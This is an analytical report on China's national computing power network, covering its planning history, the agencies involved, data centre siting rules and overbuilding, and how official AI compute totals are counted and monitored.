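# China's national computing power network: does it combine computing power or only schedule it?

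## What the network is and why its purpose is disputed

The national integrated computing power network (全国一体化算力网) is a Chinese government project to link data centres across the country, so that a user in one province can run work on machines in another. Computing power is the capacity of chips to carry out calculations. Chinese policy divides it into three kinds: general capacity for everyday software, intelligent capacity for artificial intelligence (AI), and supercomputing capacity, mostly for science. National totals are measured in EFLOPS; one EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) calculations per second. In June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity, up 177 per cent in a year, according to *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. That total depends on the numerical precision assumed in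 the count, and it includes sites with many different owners.

The government defines the network as digital infrastructure that promotes the integrated scheduling and operation of all kinds of compute, nationwide and on a large scale, according to a National Data Administration (NDA) official interviewed in People's Daily's *促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024). The official described a "reservoir" of capacity at a few national locations and a hierarchy of scheduling platforms from the national level down to provinces and cities. The government would guide the system and the market would operate it.

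The national computing network carries a customer's data and task to the chips and brings the result back, as People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explained. Chinese officials like to compare the network to the power grid, but the comparison misleads on this point because a grid carries electricity to the customer. With the computing network, a radiologist at a hospital in Jingzhou, in Hubei province, uploads CT scans to an AI diagnostic system and has a preliminary assessment in under ten seconds.

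### From a data centre plan to one of "six networks"

The project is older than the current demand for AI chips. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces the name "East Data West Computing" to a March 2020 document of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planner, and to a pilot in the western city of Lanzhou that September. In December 2020, the NDRC and three other departments published guidelines for a national system of data centres. *Norms to spur big data collaborations* (Ouyang, 2020) lists the aims for 2025 as a better balance between east and west, more efficient use of electricity and fewer barriers to sharing government data.

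A May 2021 plan for carrying out the scheme, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, named eight regions as hubs and listed better scheduling of compute between regions among its goals. The plan also warned against overbuilding, saying that regions should avoid rushing in all at once and upsetting the balance of supply and demand.

On 17 February 2022 the government fully launched East Data West Computing, approving the eight hubs and ten data centre zones within them. Chinese documents call these zones "clusters", a word that elsewhere in computing means a set of chips working as one machine. Here it means an area of land with many sites and owners. Four of the hubs are near users: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, have cheap land and plentiful energy.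 The NDRC expected demand for compute to grow by more than 20 per cent a year while the eastern regions ran short of land and power, according to Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022). The western hubs were to start with work that could wait, such as offline analysis, storage and backup. Officials presented the scheme as the successor to the large state projects that had moved water, gas and electricity across the country.

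In December 2023 the NDRC, the newly founded NDA and three other authorities issued an implementation plan that focused on the network itself. According to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023), the plan aimed by the end of 2025 to place more than 60 per cent of the country's new compute in the hubs and to make compute cheaper and easier to use. The authorities also wanted western hubs to pair up with cities in the centre and east, so that work would flow along regular routes, but they did not want all of it to go west. The NDA official interviewed by People's Daily said that securities trading and self-driving cars need a data centre nearby.

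The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In a box on new infrastructure, translated in Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan*, the planners promised a platform for monitoring and scheduling compute, and standards for pooling it and connecting it to the network. In the chapter on compute, algorithms and data, they promised stronger nationwide monitoring and scheduling, lower costs for small firms, and "feasibility studies" for building "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". Here "clusters" does seem to mean very large groups of AI chips. Neither passage mentions training a single model across several sites.

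A month later the network moved up in rank again when the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading policy body, called on 28 April 2026 for faster planning and construction of six kinds of infrastructure, according to China Daily's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on economic situation and work* (2026). They are water, power grids, computing, next-generation communications, urban underground pipes and logistics, and officials now call them the "six networks". Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) presented them as a way to raise domestic demand and steady the economy. By August the expected investment in all six had reached 25 trillion yuan, about $3.7 trillion, over five years, according to Caixin Global's *China's Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger and More Complicated* (2026). Most of that money is unrelated to AI. CGTN (2026),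 the state broadcaster's international arm, put the figure for water alone at more than 6 trillion yuan.

### Who does what

The NDRC sets the overall plan and leads the work on funding. According to Caixin Global, it created a coordination mechanism in August 2026 that includes grid operators, telecoms companies and compute suppliers, then began work on financial, fiscal and pricing support for the six networks.

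The NDA, which opened in October 2023, is in charge of the network project and is responsible for turning the monitoring and scheduling platform from a trial into a working system. Cheng (2026) reported that the NDA's digital economy work plan for this year again includes a faster build-out. The trial platform is at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, a research institute that the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded in 2018. The laboratory had earlier worked with Huawei on its own network, the China Computing Net. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* described that network as a grid of AI centres and supercomputers that allocates compute like a public utility. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, expected that users would soon pay for compute as they pay for electricity, without caring where it comes from.

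The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the telecoms and computing industries and has its own programme, which partly overlaps with the NDA's. MIIT and five other bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which sets yearly targets. MIIT also reports how much compute the country has, and one of its vice ministers gave the headline figure in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). A later action plan for connecting public compute, *算力互联互通行动计划*, builds on earlier plans from both the NDA and MIIT. Its targets are to match supply and demand across owners, chip types and regions by 2026 and to reach basic nationwide interconnection by 2028. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy attached to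 MIIT, does much of the measuring. It has published a national index of computing power since 2021, and the second edition is the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022).

The three state telecom carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, do much of the building, and they own long-distance cables as well as data centres. China Telecom's cloud business, Tianyi Cloud, said in *东数西算加快云网与数据融合 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022) that it had chosen a layout in 2020 that closely matched the hubs in the government's plan, with Inner Mongolia and Guizhou for storage and offline analysis and the four densely populated hub regions for work that needs quick responses. China Mobile runs a large data centre in Qingyang, Gansu, and its own scheduling platform. In February 2026 the head of the commission that supervises central state-owned enterprises told them to act as key providers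 of AI computing infrastructure, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).

Nobody on this list can yet assign jobs to every machine in the country. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that it was still undecided whether the network needs a unified scheduling authority and how the parties should share the proceeds.

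### Ten sites with 1,000 chips each

What the network could do for AI depends on whether the work is training or inference. In training, chips process enormous quantities of text or images to build a model, adjusting its internal numbers a little at each step. When many chips train one model, they must keep exchanging their results, so engineers put them close together in a training cluster, joined by a very fast local network. Inference is running a finished model for its users. Each request is separate and needs only a few chips, or a few dozen for a big model, so an operator can spread inference over many smaller sites.

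Someone training a model can usually be far from the data centre, since a delay of some milliseconds in sending instructions matters little in a job that lasts weeks. That is why the NDA lists training among the tasks that can be done in the west. Whether the chips can be far from each other is a separate question.

Take ten data centres in ten cities, each with 1,000 identical chips. There are four things a government or company might do with them.

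The network might only monitor its computing sites, tracking what capacity exists, where it is and how busy it is. A control room would show, for example, that six sites were full and four were idle, but no work would move between them at this stage. Deng Qing of Pengcheng Laboratory called the monitoring system the "eyes" of the network and a precondition for everything else it does.

The network might only schedule work, or dispatch it, which means sending each whole, separate job to a site with free capacity. Suppose ten users each have a job that needs 1,000 chips, and all ten try the same few eastern sites first. Without a scheduler, some of them wait while chips in the west stand idle. With one, each job goes to its own site, and all ten run at the same time on 10,000 chips in total. Each user still has only 1,000 chips. Training a model that would take 10,000 chips 30 days is 300,000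 chip-days of work, so it would take 300 days on a single 1,000-chip site, however well the network schedules jobs.

The network might aggregate the ten sites, meaning that their chips would work on one job at the same time. Each site could hold a copy of the model, train it on a share of the data and exchange updates with the other nine over long-distance lines. If the exchange took no time, the user would have a 10,000-chip machine and the run would finish in 30 days. In practice the exchange takes time, and how much is a technical question.

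Or it might give one user a very large amount of capacity, which is concentration. The simplest way is to build an eleventh site with 10,000 chips. Another is to remove the existing users from all ten sites and give the sites to one customer. That customer would then have 10,000 chips in ten separate places, which would work well for ten experiments of 1,000 chips each or for serving a finished model to the public. To train one model on all the chips at once, the customer would still need aggregation.

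Scheduling can fill all ten sites, but only aggregation or concentration gives one user 10,000 chips. The distinction is hard to see in the sources because many of them use the word "pool". South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* described the hubs coming together "into a pool", and Xinhua wrote that a national service platform would "centrally pool" the country's resources. In cloud computing, a pool is commonly just a shared stock from which each customer rents a part. The Xinhua report also describes a marketplace with more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers, which is scheduling or even just buying and selling. The technical rules may eventually be more exact. In April 2026, Chinese experts reviewed two draft standards, one on pooling resources in AI computing facilities and one on connecting resources to the network,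 according to SESEC's *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026).

### Two readings of the same project

On one reading, the network is meant to reduce waste. Local governments built data centres without enough regard to who would use them, many of the machines are poorly used, and American export controls make the best chips hard to replace. A national platform would find spare capacity and send work to it, giving small firms cheaper compute. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China makes this case in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). If this is right, the network would typically supply ten users with 1,000 chips each, and the very large sites in the Five-Year Plan are a separate matter.

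On the other reading, the state is preparing capacity for one concentrated AI programme. It is learning where the chips are, writing common standards so that more sites can take more kinds of job, and studying how to build very large sites. In an emergency, or for a project of high enough rank, it could then direct much of this capacity to a few chosen laboratories. Johnson (2025), for instance, placed state-built compute centres in a "new national system" whose aims include artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. On this reading, the network exists mainly to serve the user with 10,000 chips, and it serves the ten smaller users until that capacity is needed.

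Foreign analysts care because a national network of data centres is one of the places they would look for a crash programme, a sudden, centrally directed push for the most powerful AI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concluded that Washington and its partners have no reliable way to track China's progress in AI. Analysts also disagree about how much Chinese policymakers prioritise AGI. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AGI is not their goal, while CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that it was becoming a higher priority but was not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

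Misjudging the network's purpose in either direction could have serious consequences. An analyst who mistakes a scheme to fill idle servers for a crash programme may help to start a race against a project that does not exist. Such a race has support in the United States, where the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first (*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, 2024). An analyst who makes the opposite mistake could dismiss a real crash programme as regional development while it is being assembled.

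The number to watch also depends on the reading. If the network can combine computing power, the national total of 2,185 EFLOPS is a rough ceiling on what one Chinese project could use, and it is worrying. If the network can only schedule computing power, that total is a poor guide to the largest model anyone in China could train, and analysts should look for the biggest single site.

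## How China decides where data centres are built

China's central government picks the regions for data centres and sets the limits. Provinces and cities then approve individual projects and provide the land and power. Companies, many of them state-owned, pay for the buildings and chips.

### How a region becomes a hub

The NDRC and three other central bodies chose the eight hub regions in the May 2021 plan based on energy supply, industry, market demand and climate. Each region then had to write a construction plan proposing where its data centre zones would go, how large they would be, how much energy they would use and what standards a project would have to meet to get in. The central bodies brought in experts to assess these proposals. In principle, a hub that crossed provincial borders could start with two zones and a single-province hub with one. That would have allowed twelve zones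 in total, but the government approved ten.

Hub status matters mainly because of energy. Chinese authorities ration energy use through quotas, and a big data centre needs a large one. The 2021 plan offered help with quotas to projects inside a hub's zones. The central government's *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, a plan for greener data centres and 5G with targets for 2025, also discourages building elsewhere. New large data centres should in principle go inside the zones, and local governments should not offer land or tax favours to new data centres outside the hubs.

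These documents repeatedly use the phrase "in principle" (原则上), which leaves room for exceptions. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is expanding a large site outside the hubs, in Datong, Shanxi province. The Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau approved the site's power connection in *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025). The connection includes a substation with two working transformers of 150 megavolt-amperes each, enough for a load of somewhat under 300 megawatts. Much of the state's money has also gone outside the hubs. Reuters reviewed procurement documents in July 2025 and found 12.4 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres so far that year, most of it in Xinjiang, in the far west.

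### The numbers a new site has to meet

Most of the limits come from four documents: the May 2021 plan, MIIT's October 2023 action plan, the December 2023 implementation plan for the network, and the NDRC-led July 2024 plan for low-carbon data centres (*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*).

| Measure | Limit or target | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Share of China's new compute in hub regions | at least 60% by end of 2025 | December 2023, repeated July 2024 |
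| One-way delay for a data centre in a zone | 20 milliseconds | May 2021 |
| One-way delay for a data centre inside a city | 10 milliseconds | May 2021 |
| Delay between important sites in a city | 1 millisecond | October 2023 |
| Delay between important sites in the hubs | 5 milliseconds | October 2023 |
| Power usage effectiveness, new large sites | 1.25 or lower | July 2024 |
| Power usage effectiveness, sites in hubs | 1.2 or lower | July 2024 |
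| Green share of power, new sites in hubs | above 80% by end of 2025 | July 2024 |
| National rack-up rate | at least 60% by end of 2025 | July 2024 |
| Local rack-up rate that blocks new large sites | below 50% | July 2024 |

New capacity anywhere in a hub region counts towards the 60 per cent target, and the hub regions include Shanghai and Shenzhen. A company could therefore help to meet the target by adding chips in either city, without moving any work west.

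Latency, the delay in sending data, limits what a distant data centre can do for its users. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a 20-millisecond limit would allow about 4,000 kilometres of cable, enough to cross most of China. A project manager at a server company told Reuters in 2025 that many facilities, especially in the remote west, still missed that limit. Indirect routes and slow equipment are probably to blame, since distance alone can hardly explain the delays. Planners had already called for fewer detours in 2021. In 2023 MIIT set a standard that took distance into account, asking that the delay on links between zones be no more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum for the route. It wanted 80 per cent of zones' links to comply by 2025.

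Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, a site uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computing equipment. In 2024 the NDRC tightened the limits in the earlier green plan, which were 1.3 for new large sites and 1.25 in the hubs. Sites in cold places can meet the limits more easily, which is another reason to build in the north and west.

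The main check on overbuilding is the rack-up rate, which a government glossary defines as the number of racks in use divided by the total number. If less than half of a city's racks are in use, the city should not plan new zones or large data centres. The rule covers data centres that have been running for at least a year, so a city in the middle of a building boom can approve more sites before its empty racks count against it. A rack also counts as used once it holds equipment, even if that equipment does very little.

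### Approval, land and power

Provincial and city governments apply these limits to individual data centres. In 2021 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission invited proposals for new data centres, had experts review them against the city's construction guidelines, and published a list of those that would receive energy quotas. Five companies each had a project on the list with 3,000 racks and a design load of 18 megawatts. The commission ran a similar review two years later (Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2023). The projects that passed included a data centre park bearing the name of the state carrier China Unicom and a data centre proposed by a waste-recycling company.

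Inner Mongolia's regional government controls location more directly. In guidance from June 2024, it told developers to put any new data centre of 3,000 standard racks or more in the Horinger zone, near the regional capital Hohhot. A developer who builds elsewhere loses the region's support. A local committee approves land use inside the zone. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, got approval there in 2024 for a first phase covering about 12 hectares, with four data centre buildings and their own substation, according to China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024).

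Central and local governments have set conflicting policies on electricity prices. In June 2024, Inner Mongolia promised to keep its prices low for data centres. A month later, the NDRC's low-carbon plan told provinces to scrap the discounts they had created for energy-hungry industries. The NDRC made one exception to its general strictness, for AI computing centres that belong to the state's national layout for AI. It said provinces should speed up these centres' energy reviews and make sure they get electricity.

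Planners increasingly treat data centres and power stations as one project. In July 2026 the NDRC and the National Energy Administration required developers for the first time to plan new data centres together with renewable power, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). In Zhongwei, the data centre zone in Ningxia, a solar farm already supplies data centres directly. A 1.5-gigawatt wind farm about 40 kilometres to the south was due to connect to the grid in September to supply power at night, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026).

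Several kinds of organisation build data centres in China. The state carrier China Mobile has one in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with a peak capacity of 6,700 PFLOPS, according to Newsgd's *Inner Mongolia leads way in green computing, data storage*. Internet companies and banks build centres for their own use. China Datang, a state power company, planned a 3.4 billion yuan centre in Ulanqab, in the same region, for its own digital operations and for outside customers. Local governments have built many others, and these are the centres the central government is worried about.

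### Why provinces built too much

Officials knew before the boom began that many racks in western data centres were empty. The government put the centres' utilization rate at 30 per cent in the green plan and aimed for more than 50 per cent by 2025. Construction then sped up. Developers were due to start 14 data centre projects worth 68.57 billion yuan in Horinger during 2022, the year the hubs won approval, according to China Daily's *Horinger New Area promotes data center projects* (2022). State investment in computing centres nationwide rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to Reuters's count of procurement documents.

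Chinese local governments compete with one another for growth, and investment is the quickest way to produce it. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025), a Bloomberg report, linked that competition to decades of fast growth, but also to public debt and chronic overcapacity. Computing power fits this pattern well because Beijing had named it as a priority, a data centre is a large investment that a city can start quickly, and capacity in EFLOPS is easy to set as a target. The Shenzhen government set a goal of 25 EFLOPS of AI capacity for 2025. MIIT's national targets for that year implied about 105 EFLOPS, so Shenzhen alone planned for nearly a quarter of the national total, if both figures assume the same numerical precision.

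Subsidies made the investments look cheaper than they were, and some rewarded size. Under its 2024 guidance, Inner Mongolia offered an allocation of renewable power capacity to AI centres that cost at least 10 billion yuan and exceeded 10,000 PFLOPS. A developer could qualify once the centre was complete, even if it had no customers. The region also offered money to firms that bought compute, but the sums were far smaller, at most 2 million yuan a year per buyer.

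The project manager who spoke to Reuters said that investors and local governments also expected government bodies and state-owned firms to buy the capacity, and so built without considering real demand. This is probably the most important cause, because a subsidy only reduces the losses from building too much, while a developer who counts on a guaranteed buyer doesn't see that risk at all.

Many of the resulting sites were also too small to train large general-purpose models. CAICT explained in a November 2025 report that this takes a centre with at least 10,000 advanced chips and capacity in the EFLOPS range, while a few hundred PFLOPS is enough for small models and inference. A city that built a mid-sized centre in the hope of attracting a leading AI laboratory therefore had a site that the laboratory could not use for its main work. CAICT also found that use varied widely between AI computing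 centres, and said that those led by local governments or state investment platforms in particular needed to provide more value.

### The restrictions of 2025

In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained publicly about the duplication. At a meeting on urban development, he listed AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, then asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). People's Daily printed the remarks on its front page. State media usually publish his more formal comments, so the message would have been clear to local officials. He had warned them in March 2024 against creating "industry bubbles".

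The NDRC had started to act some months before, when it ordered a national census of compute that spring with MIIT and the NDA. Shanghai's notice required companies to report their investment, capacity, rack-up rates, number of chips and the share of those chips made in China, as of midnight on 31 March 2025. This covered sites that were running, under construction or planned. The commission told companies that the results would help to improve the layout of compute, match supply with demand and speed up work on the national computing network. It also forbade them to leak the data.

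Alongside this nationwide assessment, the NDRC introduced new restrictions, according to Reuters, which cited two sources and a document it had seen. The NDRC looked more closely at any project planned after 20 March 2025 and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. One person familiar with the matter said it also wanted developers to show a customer's agreement to buy the compute and to meet a minimum rate of use. Reuters could not establish the thresholds, and the NDRC did not comment.

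The purchase agreement addresses the main problem, since developers can no longer build in the hope that a state buyer will turn up. But if a city's own state firm can sign the agreement to buy from the city's own data centre, the machines may still be underused. Some local governments were losing confidence anyway. Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, against 11 in all of 2023, and its sources put utilization at 20 to 30 per cent.

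China's AI capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026 despite the restrictions, although part of that growth must have come from projects already under way in March 2025. Local governments also kept setting targets. In June 2026 Chongqing's government set a goal of having 100,000 PFLOPS (100 EFLOPS) of AI capacity available for scheduling by 2027, and said it would support companies building very large clusters in Xinjiang.

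### Inner Mongolia, a hub that works

By September 2026 officials were describing an "8+10+3" layout. Xinhua listed the eight hubs, the ten zones and three "computing-electricity coordination zones", which it did not name. The coordination zones are meant to put data centres where wind and solar power is plentiful and use the electricity on the spot. Xinhua's main example was Inner Mongolia, a hub where the siting policy has gone well.

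Cheap electricity is the main attraction. Xinhua put the price of green power there at about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and Inner Mongolia Daily gave 0.36 yuan for Hohhot in August 2026. The newspaper estimated that a training cluster of 10,000 chips uses more than 100 million kilowatt-hours a year and saves about 50 million yuan on its power bill. The consumption is plausible, since it works out at a little over one kilowatt per chip, including cooling. The saving looks high, because at 100 million kilowatt-hours it implies a price of about 0.86 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the place used for comparison, which the newspaper does not name.

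The climate also helps, though less than the highest figures suggest. Xinhua wrote that outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months of the year, while the local paper claimed only "more than 200 days", which is closer to seven months. But the area around Hohhot faces extremely high water stress, and many of its data centres use evaporative cooling, according to *China*, which Judge (2025) wrote for the Uptime Institute, an American organisation that certifies data centres.

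Hohhot is also unusually close to its customers for a western hub. Both Chinese reports give a delay of no more than 5 milliseconds to the Beijing area. This is believable, since light takes about 2 milliseconds to travel the roughly 400 kilometres to Beijing through fibre. The local paper gives a delay of up to 20 milliseconds to Shanghai's region and to the Greater Bay Area, just within the 2021 limit. Gansu and Ningxia are too far from Beijing to match Hohhot's delay, however much they spend on cables.

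By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia and together invested more than 200 billion yuan, according to Xinhua. Hohhot has 62 computing centres, whose owners include the three telecoms carriers, 16 financial institutions, Huawei, ByteDance and the video company Kuaishou. The city supports the industry with 128 million yuan a year and a fund of 3 billion yuan. Hohhot's AI capacity is 146 EFLOPS, about 7 per cent of the national total.

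### What 80 per cent in the hubs means

Wang and Wu (2026) reported in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* that the eight hubs held more than 80 per cent of China's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. They presented this as a sign of "increasingly concentrated development". A foreign reader could easily take it to mean that the state has gathered four-fifths of the country's AI chips into eight places and could make them work together.

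But the eight hubs cover 14 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, where many of the largest technology companies are based. Much of the country's AI capacity would be in those 14 regions even if East Data West Computing had never existed. Wang and Wu give no earlier share for comparison, so their figure cannot show how much difference the policy made.

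Each hub also has many sites. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reported 36 data centres in Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei. The hubs' 80 per cent share does not show how concentrated ownership is. The share would be the same if a hundred companies owned equal parts of it, each with 0.8 per cent of the national total, although real ownership is less even than that.

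Hohhot's 146 EFLOPS would be a formidable resource for one AI laboratory, but the city has only three clusters of 10,000 chips or more. The rest of its capacity is spread among dozens of centres that serve banks, carriers and internet companies. The local authorities can grant or refuse land, electricity and subsidies, but these powers do not let them decide what a bank runs on its servers. According to Inner Mongolia Daily, the zone's platform for monitoring and scheduling compute has arranged 98 deals worth 127 million yuan in total. That is less than a thousandth of what private companies have invested in the region.

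The siting policy has put many chips close together, which would make it easier to join sites if the state ever wanted to. Judge counted around 42 data centres, built or planned, on roughly 10 square kilometres in Horinger. A cable between two neighbours there would be a few kilometres long and add hundredths of a millisecond of delay, whereas a link to another hub adds whole milliseconds. Someone would still have to get the owners to agree, or overrule them, and then build a fast network between machines that use different chips, none of which the siting rules require.

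## How national capacity is counted and monitored

China's national total for AI computing power is roughly the number of AI chips in the country multiplied by the speed their makers claim for each one. It measures what the chips could do at full speed, whether or not anyone is using them. Chinese agencies have changed how they calculate the total, and two of them now publish different figures.

### What a data centre reports

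A November 2025 technical document from Xiamen, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档*, specifies what the city's data centres must report. It shows in detail where the numbers come from, though other cities may require different data.

Each data centre sends the city an encrypted report every day. The report lists every AI card (a circuit board carrying one or more chips) with its brand, its model, the server that holds it and its rated speed in TFLOPS (1,000 TFLOPS make one PFLOPS). It also names every customer and shows how much compute each one rented that day on Chinese chips and on Nvidia chips. For each customer, it gives hourly readings of how busy the processors, memory and network were. Data centres submit their rental contracts separately.

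The rated speed is the weak point in the count because a chip has several, depending on numerical precision, which is the number of binary digits it uses for each number. Scientific supercomputing usually needs 64 digits (FP64). AI training mostly uses 16 (FP16), and a finished model can often run on 8 or even 4. Starting from 16 digits, each halving typically makes an AI chip about twice as fast.

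Xiamen's form has a field for speed but none for precision, and data centres must enter the highest value if the manufacturer gives a range. A sample entry lists two Huawei cards, the Atlas 300T Pro and the Atlas 300I Duo, at 280 TFLOPS each. Huawei rates the 300T Pro at 280 with FP16, but it rates the 300I Duo at 280 only with 8-bit integers and at 140 with FP16. The entry is only an illustration, but a data centre that filled in the form this way would report twice the 300I Duo's FP16 speed.

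The same chips can also be counted twice. A city may own a data centre that a telecoms carrier runs and a cloud company rents, and all three may report it. Scheduling platforms also list capacity that their providers should already have reported. In 2025 a platform run by the Shanghai company INESA offered more than 18,000 PFLOPS from 15 providers, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). Xiamen gives each card an identification number, which would help the city remove duplicates, but officials announced the 2026 national totals without explaining how they remove duplicates across platforms.

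### Why the total jumped in 2025

CAICT used to estimate capacity from sales. For its index covering 2021, CAICT took the AI servers shipped in each of the previous six years and multiplied them by the average performance of a server in that year:

$$\text{AI capacity} = \sum_{\text{last 6 years}} \text{servers shipped} \times \text{average performance per server}$$

CAICT added up the computing power of servers shipped over six years and converted the total to 32-bit precision (FP32). It chose six years because that is the normal service life of a server, according to its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). A server shipped in 2016 therefore counted in full in 2021, even if it had been scrapped or was sitting in a warehouse, and dropped out of the total in 2022, even if it was still in use. This method gave 202 EFLOPS of compute of all kinds for 2021, while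 MIIT counted 140 EFLOPS in the country's computing facilities.

New construction can hardly explain the jump in the more recent official figures. China had 90 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2024, according to People's Daily. Six months later it had 788, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). The difference is equivalent to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American export controls keep out of China.

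The most likely explanation is a change in precision. The NDA now states its totals at FP16, and AI chips are many times faster at FP16 than at FP32. An outside estimate by the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, reported by 谷, supports this. It put China's AI capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024, which is eight times the official figure for that year but close to the official figure for mid-2025. The national computing power census in spring 2025 may also have found chips that earlier counts had missed.

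Figures from before and after this jump can't be compared directly. In mid-2025, China's capacity seemed to be more than seven times MIIT's implied target of about 105 EFLOPS for that year, probably mostly because the units had changed.

The figures have been more consistent since mid-2025. MIIT's total rose from 788 EFLOPS in 2025 to 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, which matches the reported annual growth of 177 per cent.

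| Date | MIIT's total (EFLOPS) | NDA's total (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 788 | 780 |
| End of 2025 | | 1,590 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2,400 |
| End of July 2026 | | 2,450 |

The NDA's figures come from China Daily (2025), which quoted the agency's head, Liu Liehong; from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026); and from 刘 (2026), *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*. The June 2026 figure comes from the head of the National Institute of Data Development, quoted by Internet Info Agency (2026). He put growth since the end of 2025 at 50.9 per cent, which fits the NDA's figure of 1,590. The two agencies' totals were almost equal in 2025, but a year later the NDA's was 10 per cent higher for the same date. They may be counting different sites or rating the same chips differently.

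### Two monitoring systems

The two agencies also have separate monitoring systems. The NDA's is the trial platform at Pengcheng Laboratory. Its screens show where AI capacity is, how heavily it is loaded and how much of it is in use. In June 2026 Wang and Wu reported that the platform covered the ten data centre zones and some places outside the hubs, with 1.37 million PFLOPS (1,370 EFLOPS), or about 72 per cent of the country's AI capacity. That implies a national total of about 1,900 EFLOPS, close to MIIT's count of 1,882 at the end of March.

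By late August the platform was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS at FP16, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). The NDA's national total had reached 2.45 million by then, so coverage was down to about 59 per cent. Part of the fall comes from using the NDA's total, which is larger than MIIT's. Even on MIIT's June figure, coverage would be only 66 per cent, as companies were adding chips faster than the platform was adding data centres.

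About 1,000 EFLOPS were therefore outside the system. The NDA has not named the owners, but a reasonable guess is that this capacity is in big technology companies' private data centres, since a company that uses all its own chips has little reason to list them. Xiamen's form also suggests this, because it applies the label "public" to all the capacity that data centres report. If the guess is right, the platform's coverage is weakest for the capacity that China's leading AI developers use.

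MIIT's system is the China Computing Power Platform, which CAICT and industry companies have been building since 2017, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026), citing Chinese media. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that MIIT announced at a conference in Langfang in September 2026 that the platform had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring" of compute nationwide. The platform had connected to ten provincial-level platforms by August 2025 and was now connecting to all 31, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026).

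MIIT's announcement gave the number of provinces connected to the platform but not the share of the country's chips it covers, and a province's own platform may cover only some of the data centres there. A week later Xinhua wrote that the platform was still "steadily connecting" the provinces. The expansion also overlapped with the year in which MIIT's total grew by 177 per cent. If MIIT uses the platform's data for its total, some of that growth may come from better counting.

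Chinese reports on the September announcement do not mention Pengcheng, and no official has publicly explained how the two systems fit together. They look like parallel projects, though some data centres probably report to both. For example, Ningxia is one of MIIT's 31 regions, and its regional platform had joined the NDA's national trial platform by 1 September 2026 (China News Service, 2026). Adding the two systems' figures together would therefore count many chips twice.

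### What 2,185 EFLOPS means in chips

The total is easier to grasp as a number of chips. Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 has 384 Ascend 910C chips and is rated at 300 PFLOPS at FP16, or about 0.78 PFLOPS per chip. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 0.99 PFLOPS at FP16. If MIIT's total is calculated at FP16, as the NDA's is, it equals about 2.8 million Ascend 910Cs or 2.2 million H100s.

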